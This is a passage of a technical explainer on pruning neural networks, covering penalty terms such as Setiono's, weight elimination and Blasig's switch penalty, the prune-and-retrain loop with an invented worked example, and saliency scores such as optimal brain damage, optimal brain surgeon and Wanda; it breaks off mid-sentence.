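The simplest alternative is weight decay, which penalises only the sum of the squared weights, the second part of Setiono's penalty. It shrinks the largest weights by the largest amounts, and these are often the ones the network needs. Hanson and Pratt objected in *Comparing Biases for Minimal Network Construction with Back-Propagation* that every weight, large or small, loses the same fraction of its size at each step.

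Weight decay also favours many small weights over a few large ones, as Reed and Marks point out in *Neural Smithing* (1999). Suppose two connections into a hidden unit carry the same information, so only the sum of their weights matters, and that sum has to be 1. The network can use one connection with a weight of 1 or both with weights of 0.5.

| Penalty on each weight | Push at 0.1 | Push at 2 | Cost of one weight of 1 | Cost of two weights of 0.5 |
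|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Absolute value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Setiono's first part, $\beta = 10$ | 1.65 | 0.024 | 0.91 | 1.43 |

The squared penalty is lower when the network keeps both connections, while the first part of Setiono's penalty is lower when it drops one. This is a strong argument against plain weight decay for a reader who wants a hidden unit with few inputs.

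The absolute-value penalty is the same for both options. Its advantage is that it pushes a weight toward zero with the same strength however small the weight becomes. If a connection reduces the error by less than it adds to the penalty, the best value for its weight is exactly zero. The drawback is that the penalty pushes useful weights just as hard as useless ones, so they end up smaller than the data alone would make them.

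The first part of Setiono's penalty is older than his method. David Rumelhart proposed a penalty of this form in 1987, and Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman worked out the details in *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting*. Their penalty depends on the ratio of each weight to a chosen scale $w_0$, and it matches the first part of Setiono's if $\beta = 1/w_0^2$. They recommended a scale of about 1 for activations of about that size, which corresponds to $\beta = 1$. When $w_0$ is very large, their penalty becomes weight decay. For two redundant connections, they found that equal weights give the smallest penalty until the sum of the weights reaches about 1.1 times $w_0$, after which eliminating one connection gives a smaller penalty.

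So the same penalty can concentrate some weights and spread out others. Weigend and colleagues saw this when they trained a network with 61 inputs and five hidden units to predict the exchange rate between the German mark and the dollar. The penalty eliminated all but one or two of the hidden units, but the weights into the surviving units were fairly small, in the range where the penalty works like weight decay. This was fine for forecasting, their main purpose, but short rules would need far fewer than 61 inputs to a unit.

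### Forcing units to behave like switches

Blasig, in *GDS*, went further and designed a penalty to produce the kind of rules he wanted to read. The penalty pushes each weight towards −6, 0 or 6, and each bias (a constant added to a unit's weighted sum) towards −3 or 3. Once the weights and biases reach these values, inputs of −1 or 1 give a weighted sum that is a multiple of 6. Adding the bias leaves a total at least 3 away from zero, where the hyperbolic tangent is within 0.005 of −1 or 1, so the unit is in effect either on or off.

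For example, suppose a unit has two inputs, each with a weight of 6. With a bias of −3, its sum is 9 when both inputs are 1, −3 when one is 1 and the other is −1, and −15 when both are −1, so the unit computes "and". With a bias of 3, the sums are 15, 3 and −9, so it computes "or". Lu and colleagues had to handle activations anywhere between −1 and 1 after pruning, and Blasig's penalty removes most of that difficulty during training.

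A threshold determines which weights go to zero and which go to 6 or −6. Blasig initially set it at 1.5 and started all the weights between −0.5 and 0.5, so at first the penalty pushed every weight towards zero. Only weights that the error pushed past the threshold moved towards 6 or −6. He then lowered the threshold by 0.5% after every 100 training patterns, by which time most superfluous weights had already decayed.

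He tested the method on DNA sequences, training the network to recognise the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches. The method left 61 of about 5,000 weights, and the error on test sequences was 6.75%, practically the same as an ordinary network's 6.77%. On a second task, predicting whether German interest rates would rise or fall, the penalty removed 90% of the weights, but the error was 25%, compared with about 20% for an ordinary network. The test set contained only about 45 cases, so the difference is two or three predictions.

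This method makes the network less flexible. Blasig acknowledged that a network with S-shaped units can compute some logical functions that a network of the same size whose units are switches cannot. Setiono's penalty lets the weights take any value, but makes extracting rules more work.

### Which error function works with the penalty?

Goh and Abidi tested Setiono's penalty with all four combinations of error function (cross-entropy or squared error) and hidden unit (tanh or sigmoid). They tried each combination on their two small data sets, one about prescribing contact lenses (a network of 27 weights) and one about the tilt of a balance (92 weights). They kept $\beta = 10$ and $\varepsilon_2 = \varepsilon_1/10{,}000$ throughout, raised $\varepsilon_1$ in steps of 0.005, and allowed about a million training cycles.

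Squared error did badly. On the balance data, no network trained with it reached the required fit once any penalty was added. On the lenses data, the tanh network reached it but the sigmoid network did not. Goh and Abidi suspected that the penalty creates more local minima, points where training gets stuck because every small change raises the loss, and that the steeper cross-entropy surface makes them easier to escape.

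The slopes of the two error functions support this explanation. With respect to an output's weighted sum, the slope is $S - t$ for cross-entropy and $(S-t)\,S(1-S)$ for half the squared error. If the output is 0.01 and should be 1, the size of the slope is 0.99 with cross-entropy but only 0.0098 with squared error. With $\varepsilon_1 = 0.02$, the penalty's slope with respect to a weight can be as large as 0.041. When an output is confidently wrong, the penalty can therefore outweigh the correction that squared error supplies for that record.

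With cross-entropy, strengthening the penalty removed more weights up to a point, then brought no further benefit. Above $\varepsilon_1 = 0.02$, training no longer converged with either type of hidden unit. In the best cases pruning removed up to half of the weights. Goh and Abidi reported that accuracy stayed high but gave no figures. Sigmoid units did better than tanh units only on connections into the hidden layer, where even their least successful runs matched or slightly beat the best tanh runs. The comparison is not quite fair, because a sigmoid unit has weights twice as large as those of an equivalent tanh unit, so the same penalty affects the two differently. The evidence for cross-entropy is stronger than the evidence for sigmoid units, though the results cover only two data sets.

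### How strong should the penalty be?

Mozer and Smolensky had rejected penalties years earlier because they considered balancing two error terms "a tricky matter". The right balance may change during training, which in their experience often settled on a compromise that only partly satisfied each term. They preferred to remove whole units.

Whether pruning removes a connection can depend on the random value its weight started with. Suppose the error is lowest when a weight $w$ is 1, and rises by $\varepsilon_1(w-1)^2$ as $w$ moves away from 1. With $\beta = 10$, adding the first part of Setiono's penalty creates two local minima, at about 0.11 and 0.89, where the sum of error and penalty is the same. If training reduces this sum in small steps, a weight that starts between 0 and 0.39 ends at about 0.11, and one that starts between 0.39 and 1 ends at about 0.89.

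Hanson and Pratt tested two related penalties that act on all the weights of a hidden unit together. On parity, which means deciding whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, as many as 75% of runs failed to converge in the time allowed. The runs that succeeded tended to use fewer hidden units. On a task of recognising spoken digits, the penalised networks did better on new recordings.

One response is to adjust the penalty's strength during training. Weigend and colleagues started with no penalty, so that the network could first use all its weights, and reconsidered the strength after each pass through the data. They raised it by an amount of the order of a millionth whenever the error was falling or already below a target. If the error was above the target and rising, they lowered the strength slightly, or cut it by 10% if the error was also above its long-term average. Blasig used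 a simpler rule, adding 0.001 when the error was below a tolerance and subtracting 0.001 when it was above. Both schemes let the user choose an acceptable amount of error, which is easier than choosing the strength of the penalty.

Setiono's penalty has fixed strengths, and Lu and colleagues gave only the general guidance that larger values allow more weights to be removed but reduce accuracy. Kamruzzaman (2010), in *RGANN*, repeats this advice and reports the learning rate but not $\varepsilon_1$, $\varepsilon_2$ or $\beta$. Kamruzzaman and Hasan (2010), in *Pattern Classification using Simplified Neural Networks with Pruning Algorithm*, don't report them either. Their pruned networks lost between 0.5 and 2.1 percentage points of accuracy on three data sets, and without the penalty strengths it is unclear whether a weaker penalty would have avoided the loss.

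The omission matters because a value that works on one data set may not work on another. Cross-entropy as defined above is a sum over all the training records, while the penalty is counted once, so with ten times as many records the same $\varepsilon_1$ has about a tenth of the relative effect. But Goh and Abidi found the same upper limit of 0.02 on data sets of 24 and 625 cases, so the scaling may be less simple in practice. *Neural Network Pruning and Pruning Parameters*, which compares two pruning techniques, concludes that having many adjustable settings can easily cancel out the benefits of such methods.

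Reed and Marks also consider the balance tricky to set in advance, but they see an advantage over Mozer and Smolensky's approach, because a penalty shrinks weights while the network is still learning, so the other weights can adapt as a connection weakens. The most practical published procedure for Setiono's penalty is still Goh and Abidi's, which fixes $\beta$ and the ratio of $\varepsilon_2$ to $\varepsilon_1$, then raises $\varepsilon_1$ in small steps until pruning stops improving or training no longer converges.

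## How does the cycle of pruning, retraining and checking work?

Training with a penalty leaves every connection in place, though many now have weights close to zero. Setiono's two tests pick out connections that can go. Lu and colleagues apply the tests over and over, retraining the network after each round of removals, until its accuracy falls too far. Their algorithm has six steps:

1. Choose an error tolerance $\eta_1$ and a removal tolerance $\eta_2$ that add up to less than 0.5.
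2. Train the full network until it reaches a chosen accuracy and every record it classifies correctly has all its outputs within $\eta_1$ of their targets.
3. Remove every input-to-hidden connection for which $\max_p |v_{pj}w_{j\ell}| \le 4\eta_2$.
4. Remove every hidden-to-output connection for which $|v_{pj}| \le 4\eta_2$.
5. If no connection passes either test, remove the input-to-hidden connection with the smallest $\max_p |v_{pj}w_{j\ell}|$.
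6. Retrain the network and measure its accuracy. If this is below an acceptable level, stop. Otherwise return to step 3.

Without step 5, pruning would end as soon as every remaining weight and product was above the limit, even if the network could easily do without more of its connections.

Step 6 ends the procedure just after the network has failed its check, so the latest network is not the one to keep. Kamruzzaman and Islam, whose method REANN uses the same loop, add an instruction to restore the previous weights. Lu and colleagues presumably did this too, since their 17-connection network scored 96.3%, above the 90% threshold.

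### A trace on an invented network

This example uses an invented network with three inputs with values between −1 and 1, two hidden units, two outputs and no thresholds. Each hidden unit's weight to the second output is the negative of its weight to the first, so the two outputs always add up to 1. With $\eta_1 = 0.39$ and $\eta_2 = 0.1$, the limit is 0.4.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Weights to the outputs |
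|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1, weight | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 and −1.5 |
| Hidden unit 1, product | 3.0 | 0.15 | 0.45 | |
| Hidden unit 2, weight | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.3 and −0.3 |
| Hidden unit 2, product | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.015 | |

In the first pass, step 3 removes the connection from input 2 to hidden unit 1 and all three connections into hidden unit 2. Step 4 removes both connections out of hidden unit 2, which eliminates the unit. Six of the ten connections are now gone, and input 2 has none left.

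Suppose that retraining leaves the other weights unchanged (real retraining would change them) and that accuracy is still acceptable. In the second pass, the products are 3.0 and 0.45 and the outgoing weights are 1.5 and −1.5, so no connection qualifies for removal. Step 5 then removes the connection with the product of 0.45, which can change an output by up to 0.1125. Within this bound, a record whose correct output was 0.61 could end up at 0.4975, with the wrong output at 0.5025. The removal is therefore not guaranteed to preserve correct classifications, and the user has to rely on the accuracy check.

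If the network passes that check, the third pass removes the only input connection left, although its product is 3.0. The hidden unit then has an activation of 0 for every record, both outputs stay at 0.5, and retraining cannot help. The user goes back to the network from the end of the second pass, which has three connections and is easy to read. It chooses the first class whenever input 1 is positive.

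### How whole inputs and hidden units drop out

The algorithm has no separate step for removing units. An input drops out when it loses its last connection, as 79 of the 86 coded inputs did in the salary and age example. The seven that remained describe salary, commission and age, so pruning discarded the other six attributes completely. Commission isn't part of the true rule, but in this artificial data it is zero exactly when the salary is at least 75,000, so it carries information about salary. The fixed input that supplied the thresholds also lost all its connections.

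A hidden unit drops out of the network when it loses all its incoming or all its outgoing connections. If it loses its outgoing connections first, every product for that unit is zero, so the next pass removes its remaining incoming connections. If the weight of 1.1 in the invented network had been 1.5, its product of 0.45 would have been too large for the first test to remove the connection, but the next pass would have removed it. A unit that has lost all its incoming connections, including its threshold, has an activation of 0. Its outgoing connections then have no effect on the error, so if the penalty still applies during retraining, it shrinks them until they are small enough to be removed.

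### Why connections go in batches

Reed and Marks describe a more cautious method, which sets one weight to zero, measures the error on all the training records, and restores the weight if the error has risen too much. With *W* weights and *M* records, trying every weight once takes on the order of $MW^2$ operations. Deleting only the least harmful weight after each round of trials, then trying all the others again, can take on the order of $MW^3$. For 356 weights and 1,000 records, that is about 127 million and 45 billion operations, respectively. Setiono's tests take about 700 multiplications for the same network and don't use the records.

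Retraining also takes time. If Lu and colleagues had retrained after every removal, they would have had to do it 339 times. Even with removals done in batches, they wanted training to be fast, so they chose a quasi-Newton method called BFGS. It needs fewer steps than ordinary gradient descent because it uses an estimate of how the slope of the error changes as well as the slope itself.

The invented network shows that pruning in batches makes the outcome less certain. Each of the six removals in the first pass met its own test. But removing hidden unit 2 could change an output's weighted sum by up to 0.3, and removing the connection from input 2 to hidden unit 1 could change it by up to another 0.15. Together they could change the sum by 0.45, the same figure that failed the test in the second pass, so the first pass had no better guarantee than the second.

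A user who wants each round to be safe can apply the joint bound, removing connections starting with the smallest product, as long as the products add up to no more than 0.4. In the first pass, this would have removed only three connections, with products of 0.015, 0.06 and 0.15, so pruning would take more rounds.

### What retraining repairs

Retraining keeps the removed weights at zero and adjusts the others to make up for the loss. Suppose a removed connection had a weight of 0.3 and its input was 1 in 90% of the records and 0 in the rest. Removing it lowers the hidden unit's sum by 0.3 for that 90%. If the unit still has a threshold, lowering the threshold by 0.3 restores the old activation exactly for those records and changes it only for the other 10%. Retraining can also increase the network's reliance on another input that carries much the same information. It can't make up for a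 removed connection that carried information no other input supplies.

Kamruzzaman and Islam plotted the training error on data about breast tumours and diabetes. The error levelled off during training, fluctuated when pruning began, and returned to its earlier level after retraining. *A New Data Mining Scheme Using Artificial Neural Networks* (Kamruzzaman and Sarkar, 2011) describes the same pattern for a later version of the method. These plots suggest that most of the damage from batch removal is temporary, at least in small networks.

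Retraining also prepares the network for the next round of pruning. If the penalty still applies, it keeps shrinking weights that are no longer needed, so connections that narrowly missed the test for removal may meet it next time. But the loop never restores a removed connection. If a connection is removed early and would have been useful later, the only remedy is to go back to an earlier version of the network.

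In the published loop, step 2 ensures the margin that Setiono's tests rely on, but step 6 checks only accuracy, so a retrained network could pass even if many records no longer meet that margin. From the second round on, the tests are therefore a rule of thumb unless the user also counts how many records still meet the margin. This count takes little extra computation because the accuracy check has already computed the outputs.

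### Choosing the accuracy threshold

The accuracy threshold is a minimum, and the final network may finish well above it. Lu and colleagues used 90% for eight artificial classification tasks. On five of them, the pruned network ended with a training accuracy between 90.1% and 91.9%, so the threshold determined how far pruning went. On the other three, it ended at 96.3% or higher. If the loop ran as described, the next round must have lowered accuracy by more than six percentage points, and a threshold of 95% would probably have given the same three networks. Such a sudden fall suggests that pruning has reached a connection the classification depends on. If accuracy instead declines gradually to 90%, the stopping point depends largely on the user's choice of threshold.

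A threshold also has to be well above what a trivial classifier would score. In the diabetes data that Kamruzzaman and Islam used, 65.1% of the people tested negative, so a network that classified everyone as negative would pass a threshold of 65% without using any input. Lu and colleagues left out two of the ten available artificial tasks because the classes were so unequal that classification was "not meaningful".

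The loop stops at the first failure, but a smaller network might still work. Step 5 tries removing only the connection with the smallest product, and a connection with a larger product may matter less. Retraining may also have settled in a poor local minimum. Before giving up, the user could restore the network and try the connection with the next smallest product, or retrain from different weights. Restarting the whole procedure can also make a large difference. In ten runs of REANN on the diabetes data, the final network had from 14 to 24 connections.

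### Training records or held-out records?

Lu and colleagues check the network on the training records, which gives a stable measurement and leaves all the data available for fitting the weights. Unlike a check on held-out records, however, this can't show whether the network is fitting chance patterns in the training records.

Accuracy measured on held-out records is noisy, especially when there are few of them. When the true accuracy is 90%, chance alone typically moves the measured figure by about one percentage point with 1,000 records and by three points with 100. A loop that stops at the first result below its threshold can easily stop too early because of a few unlucky records. It can also go on too long, since it checks many versions of the network and some will do well on the held-out records by luck. For the same reason, accuracy on those records is no longer an unbiased estimate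 once they have guided pruning, so the user needs another set to measure the pruned network's accuracy.

In *Opening the Neural Network Blackbox*, Setiono, Leow and Thong divided the data into ten equal parts. They trained on eight, used one to decide when to stop pruning, and tested the result on the last. They repeated this ten times so that each part served once as the test set. Keeping these sets separate is sound, but the parts can be small. One of their data sets describes 209 computers, which left only 21 records for deciding when to stop.

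Kamruzzaman and Hasan separate the data less carefully. They set aside validation records, but their procedure uses the test set to decide whether the simplified network is good enough, and starts again from the beginning if it isn't. This gives the procedure several chances to produce a network that does well on the test set, so the final test score is likely to be somewhat too high.

### Growing the hidden layer before pruning it

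Four hidden units were enough to start with in Lu and colleagues' example, but they acknowledged that there was no clear rule for choosing the number. If a network has too few, it can't learn the task, and if it has far too many, most of the computing time goes into training connections that pruning will later remove.

REANN grows the hidden layer before it starts pruning. It begins with one hidden unit and trains until the error has hardly changed for a set number of passes through the data (5 to 20 in the experiments). If the error on a validation set is still too large, it adds a hidden unit with random weights and trains again. Once the error is acceptable, REANN starts the cycle of pruning and retraining. On the breast tumour data, the network had one to three hidden units when growth ended.

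Kamruzzaman and Islam argue that growing a network takes less computation, because the method tries small networks first, and requires less from the user. The second claim is only partly true. The user no longer chooses the number of hidden units, but must specify how long the error has to stay level and how much error is acceptable. It is also unclear where the validation set came from, because the experiments divide each data set only into training and test records. If Kamruzzaman and Islam used the test records to decide when to stop growing the network, the reported accuracy has the same weakness as in Kamruzzaman and Hasan's procedure.

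Kamruzzaman and Hasan begin with one hidden unit, train the network only partially, and prune it straight away. If accuracy is then too low, they add a hidden unit and go back to training. This avoids training a large network, but it risks removing connections before training has shown whether they are useful.

Kamruzzaman and Sarkar speed up network growth by freezing the weights into any hidden unit whose output has stopped changing between training stages, and training only the remaining weights. They criticise an earlier growing method that stopped only when it classified every training record correctly. They point out that perfect classification is impossible on most real data sets, and that higher training accuracy doesn't guarantee higher accuracy on new records.

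### Removing whole units

Setiono, Leow and Thong remove an entire input or hidden unit at a time. Their networks predict a number, such as a car's fuel consumption. To obtain rules, they replace each hidden unit's S-shaped curve with three straight pieces and write a separate linear formula for each combination of pieces. They need to keep the number of hidden units small because the eight they started with allow 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations, compared with three for a single unit. In the fuel consumption example, one of their smallest pruned networks had one hidden unit and seven of its original 26 inputs.

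Removing units involves far fewer decisions than removing connections. A network with 26 inputs and eight hidden units has 34 units that could be removed, but 208 input-to-hidden connections. However, when only units are removed, every remaining hidden unit stays connected to every remaining input. Lu and colleagues' network had 11 connections between its seven inputs and three hidden units, and no hidden unit had more than five inputs. If it had kept all the connections, it would have had 21, and each hidden unit would have had seven inputs.

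Setiono and colleagues stopped pruning when removing a unit lowered accuracy on the held-out records by more than 5%. If each drop is measured against the network just before the removal, ten removals that each lower accuracy by slightly less than 5% would leave only about 60% of the original accuracy. Comparing with the original network, or using a fixed threshold as Lu and colleagues did, prevents losses from building up this way.

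If a hidden unit still has too many inputs when pruning ends, the same cycle can be applied to that unit. In *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, Setiono (1997) treats the unit's activation values as classes, trains a new network to predict them, and prunes that network. He repeats this until every hidden unit has fairly few inputs.

### Pruning without retraining

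A method called FERNN does not retrain the network. It trains a full network with one hidden layer once, then uses information gain to find the hidden units that best separate the classes. Information gain is how much knowing a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class.

Suppose 100 records are divided equally between two classes, so the uncertainty about a record's class is 1 bit. A hidden unit's activation is above 0.2 for 50 records, of which 45 belong to the first class. Only 5 of the other 50 belong to that class. Knowing which side of 0.2 the activation falls on therefore reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits. If a unit instead split the classes 30 to 20 on one side and 20 to 30 on the other, the gain would be only 0.03 bits, and there would be little reason to keep that unit in FERNN. For each relevant unit, the method chooses the dividing point with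 the largest gain, keeps the incoming connections with large weights, and generates rules that determine which side of the point an activation falls on.

Selecting connections by the size of $w$ alone is safer among the connections into one hidden unit than across a whole network. Those connections all share the same outgoing weights, so ranking them by $|w_{j\ell}|$ gives the same order as ranking them by Setiono's product. The outgoing weights matter only when comparing hidden units, which FERNN does by information gain.

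FERNN can probably manage without retraining because its rules depend only on which side of a dividing point each activation falls. If the dividing point is 0.2, removing a connection can shift an activation from 0.9 to 0.7 without affecting the rule. The same drop would push an activation of 0.25 across the dividing point, and no later training would move it back. In experiments, FERNN nevertheless produced decision trees of about the same size and predictive accuracy as those from a method that prunes and retrains. Much of the computation in the cycle may therefore be avoidable for small classification tasks.

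## Is a small weight always an unimportant one?

The pruning cycle chooses connections by the size of a weight, or of two weights multiplied together. Size is only an indirect measure of how much worse the network would classify without a connection. Removing a connection with a small weight can make the network fail, while removing one with a large weight may barely affect it. Since the late 1980s researchers have devised scores that estimate the damage more directly but take more computation.

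### Large weights on unneeded inputs

Mozer and Smolensky used the small network described earlier, in which one input fully determines the answer, to show how misleading a large weight can be. The network had four inputs, A to D, and one hidden unit. They trained it 100 times, starting from different random weights each time, and averaged the results.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the answer | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
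| Average weight | 3.15 | 1.23 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| Estimated relevance | 0.46 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The weights follow the correlations, although the network needs only A. The relevance estimates in the last row are near zero for all but A.

Mozer and Smolensky defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. To estimate this without removing anything, they imagined a gate $\alpha_i$ on the output $o_i$ of each unit, so that a unit $j$ in the next layer computes

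$$o_j = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}\,\alpha_i\,o_i\Big)$$

A gate of 1 leaves the unit as it is, and a gate of 0 removes it. The slope of the error at $\alpha_i = 1$ shows how fast the error starts to rise as the gate closes. Extending that slope in a straight line to $\alpha_i = 0$ gives the estimate:

$$\rho_i = E_{\alpha_i=0} - E_{\alpha_i=1} \approx -\left.\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_i}\right|_{\alpha_i=1}$$

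The procedure that calculates the slopes for training can calculate these slopes too, for all units at once.

The estimate assumes that the error changes in a straight line as the gate closes, so it can be inaccurate when the error follows a curve. Removing A raised the error by 5.36, more than ten times the estimate, presumably because a well-trained output unit sits on the flat part of its S-shaped curve, where closing the gate slightly has little effect. The estimate still ranked A first, and pruning requires only the correct ranking.

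The choice of error function also affects the ranking. In the toy problem with a simple rule and one exception, one hidden unit handles the rule and another the exception. When Mozer and Smolensky measured error by the absolute gap between output and target, the relevances were 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With squared error they were 0.029 and 0.033, so pruning would have removed the rule unit and kept the exception unit. This happened because the slope of the squared error falls to zero as an output approaches its target, and the network had learned the rule better than the exception, which it learned last.

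Setiono's product cannot correct the weights in the table, because with one hidden unit all four inputs share the same outgoing weight. The order of the weights is still usable, since a pruner that removes the smallest first, for as long as accuracy holds, would remove D, C and B and leave A. The weight of 1.23 is misleading only if the pruner stops at a fixed weight size. This is a good reason for the step in Lu and colleagues' algorithm that removes the smallest product even when it is over the limit.

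The order can be less helpful when several inputs matter together. Mozer and Smolensky also trained a network to tell eastbound from westbound toy trains using seven features, six of which correlated with the direction. Two features are enough to tell the trains apart, but only two of the 21 possible pairs work. Pruning by relevance found one of those pairs in all 100 runs, while the other procedures they tried succeeded in 50% to 90% of runs.

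### Deleting a connection and measuring the result

The most direct test of a weight's importance is the cautious method that Reed and Marks describe. It removes each weight in turn, measures the result and restores the weight. This accounts for everything that the weight's size leaves out, including the outgoing weights, the typical size of the input and how close each unit is to saturation.

The direct test is slow, which was a serious obstacle in the early 1990s. With 356 weights and 1,000 records, a present-day computer can test every weight once in a fraction of a second, and can repeat all the tests after each deletion in a few minutes at most. The test is therefore practical for anyone who prunes a network of this size in order to read it. But the time needed to test every weight once grows with the square of the number of weights, so a network a thousand times larger takes a million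 times as long. A language model with 7 billion weights would need 7 billion runs through the data.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure. With 1,000 records, it changes in steps of 0.1 percentage points, and many deletions will leave it unchanged. Training error distinguishes between most of these deletions because it also reflects how far each output moved. Like Setiono's tests, neither measure identifies which connections can be removed together, so the tests must be repeated after every deletion.

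### Estimating the damage from curvature

Le Cun and colleagues estimated the rise in error, which they called the saliency of a weight, without deleting anything. If each weight $u_i$ changes by $\delta u_i$, the error changes by

$$\delta E = \sum_i g_i\,\delta u_i + \tfrac12\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta u_i^2 + \tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta u_i\,\delta u_j + \dots$$

Here $g_i$ is the slope of the error with respect to $u_i$, and the $h$ terms are second derivatives, which describe how the slopes themselves change. Three simplifications make the formula manageable:

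1. Training has reached a minimum of the error, so all the slopes are zero.
2. The error is nearly quadratic around that minimum, so the higher terms are negligible.
3. The effects of deleting several weights simply add up, so the terms that combine two weights can go.

Deleting weight $k$ means $\delta u_k = -u_k$, which leaves

$$s_k = \tfrac12\,h_{kk}\,u_k^2$$

Optimal brain damage scores each weight as half the weight squared times the curvature of the error with respect to that weight. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100 scores 0.5, while a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.2 scores only 0.1. Calculating the curvatures takes about as much work as calculating the slopes.

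Hassibi and Stork kept the terms that combine two weights, because these were large in every problem they examined. Their method, optimal brain surgeon, looks for the adjustment of all the other weights that best makes up for deleting weight $q$. It minimises $\tfrac12\,\delta w^{T}H\,\delta w$, where $H$ is the table of all the second derivatives, on the condition that $\delta w_q = -w_q$. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier $\lambda$ for the condition, gives $\delta w = -\lambda H^{-1}e_q$, where $e_q$ has a 1 in position $q$ and zeros elsewhere. The condition then fixes $\lambda$ at $w_q/[H^{-1}]_{qq}$, so

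$$\delta w = -\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e_q, \qquad L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

$L_q$ is the rise in error after the adjustment.

An invented example shows why the adjustment matters. Three weights each have a curvature of 1. The first two carry nearly the same information, so their mixed second derivative is 0.9, and the third is independent of both.

| Weight | Size | Brain damage score | Brain surgeon score |
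|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.095 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.061 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Magnitude pruning and optimal brain damage both delete the third weight, which raises the error by 0.125. Optimal brain surgeon deletes the second weight and raises the first from 1.0 to 1.72 to compensate, so the error rises only half as much. Retraining after either of the other two methods would not undo any of the 0.125 increase, because nothing else in the network can compensate for the loss of the third weight.

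### The early comparisons

Le Cun and colleagues compared their saliency score with weight size as a way to choose which weights to delete from a network that recognised handwritten digits and had 2,578 adjustable weights. Deleting by saliency raised the error much less. The predicted rise in error matched the actual rise until about 30% of the weights had been deleted, after which the simplifying assumptions behind the prediction no longer held. The comparison appears to have involved no retraining, and deleting by size does worst without it.

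Hassibi and Stork compared all three methods on exclusive-or, the task of detecting when exactly one of two inputs is on. They trained a network of nine weights until it made no errors, then used each method to delete one weight. Magnitude pruning deleted a weight into the output unit, and the network could not relearn the task however long it was retrained. Optimal brain damage also deleted the wrong weight. When training began from other weights, these two methods sometimes deleted the right one, but only optimal brain surgeon did so every time. A network this small has almost no spare weights, so deleting the wrong one ruins it, which seldom happens in a larger network.

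Their better-known results concern the MONK's problems, three artificial benchmark tasks. Optimal brain surgeon cut the networks from 58 weights to 14, from 39 to 15 and from 39 to 4, with no change in training or test accuracy. The larger networks had been trained with weight decay but not pruned, so these figures show how many weights were superfluous but not how many of them magnitude pruning would have found. Setiono later tried his penalty and removal tests on the MONK's problems and two other kinds of task, and reported that many of the resulting networks had fewer connections than any in the earlier literature.

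Optimal brain surgeon also takes a lot of computation. In *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, a follow-up to the original paper, Hassibi, Stork and colleagues put the number of operations per deletion at the number of records times the square of the number of weights. That is about as many as deleting each weight in turn and measuring the result. They tried an approximation that took less computation by using only part of the information in $H$, but it left 28, 27 and 11 weights on the three problems where the full method left 14, 16 and 4.

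### The case for size

Setiono's tests do not judge a connection into a hidden unit by its own weight alone, since they multiply it by the weight that follows. Gorodkin, Hansen and colleagues (1997), in *Universal Distribution of Saliencies for Pruning in Layered Neural Networks*, showed that this comes surprisingly close to optimal brain damage. For a network with one layer of tanh hidden units, a single linear output and squared error, the brain damage score of the connection from input $\ell$ to hidden unit $j$ is

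$$s_{j\ell} = \tfrac12\,v_j^2\,w_{j\ell}^2 \times \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(1-\alpha_{ji}^2\big)^2 x_{\ell i}^2$$

The last factor is an average over the *k* training records. If there are many records, the inputs are independent and of similar size, and the weights scatter randomly around zero, this average is about the same for every connection. Ranking by $|v_j w_{j\ell}|$ then gives the same order as the brain damage score, without computing second derivatives. For connections out of the hidden units, the score is proportional to $v_j^2$, so ranking them by size is enough. Setiono's tests use these two quantities. Gorodkin and colleagues found a similar result for an S-shaped output.

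Real data can easily break these assumptions. For inputs of 0 or 1, the average of $x^2$ is the share of records in which the input is 1. If two connections into the same hidden unit have equal products, but one input is 1 in 90% of records and the other in 10%, the first may score about nine times as high. Saturation has an even larger effect. When a hidden unit's activations stay near 0.95 or −0.95, the factor $(1-\alpha^2)^2$ is about a hundredth of its value for activations near zero. The product also has the weakness that Hassibi and Stork found in optimal brain damage, since it doesn't account for how one connection can take over from another.

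A weight's size is a better guide to its importance when training includes a penalty on large weights. Suppose the error rises by $\tfrac12 h(w-1)^2$ as a weight moves away from 1, and training adds a penalty of $0.05w^2$. The sum is smallest at $w = h/(h+0.1)$. With a curvature $h$ of 1 the weight settles at 0.91, and with a curvature of 0.01 it settles at 0.09. Without the penalty, both weights would have been 1, and their sizes would not have shown which one matters more to the network's error.

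Prechelt (1996), in *Connection Pruning with Static and Adaptive Pruning Schedules*, objected that scores based on curvature require training to the minimum of the error first, which on many problems makes the network fit chance patterns so closely that later pruning often cannot undo it. He preferred a score that works at any point in training. It compares a weight's distance from zero with how much the training changes to that weight vary from record to record, and gives a low value to a weight that could plausibly be zero.

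The remaining argument for pruning by size is that retraining corrects its mistakes. Hassibi and Stork called this "simply wishful thinking" if the mistakes are many, and their follow-up found cases where retraining did harm. On a noisy two-class task with a network of 64 weights, optimal brain damage with retraining tended to raise the error on new records, while optimal brain surgeon without retraining lowered it until 22 weights had been removed. In a network that controlled a photocopier's voltage, cutting 65 weights to 34 raised the test error from 0.012 to 0.023 with optimal brain damage but left it at 0.012 with optimal brain surgeon. Hassibi and colleagues concluded that retraining had made the pruned networks fit the noise in the training data again. However, these networks had only a few dozen weights, the inventors of optimal brain surgeon reported the results themselves, and later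 results on large networks have been much more favourable to retraining.

### Taking the size of the input into account

Setiono's limits assume that no input is larger than 1, which is far from true in language models. Within a layer, a few activations are much larger than the rest. Deleting the weight from input $j$ to unit $i$ changes that unit's weighted sum by $W_{ij}x_j$, so a small weight on a very large input can matter a great deal.

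Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, based a score on this, which they named Wanda, for "weights and activations":

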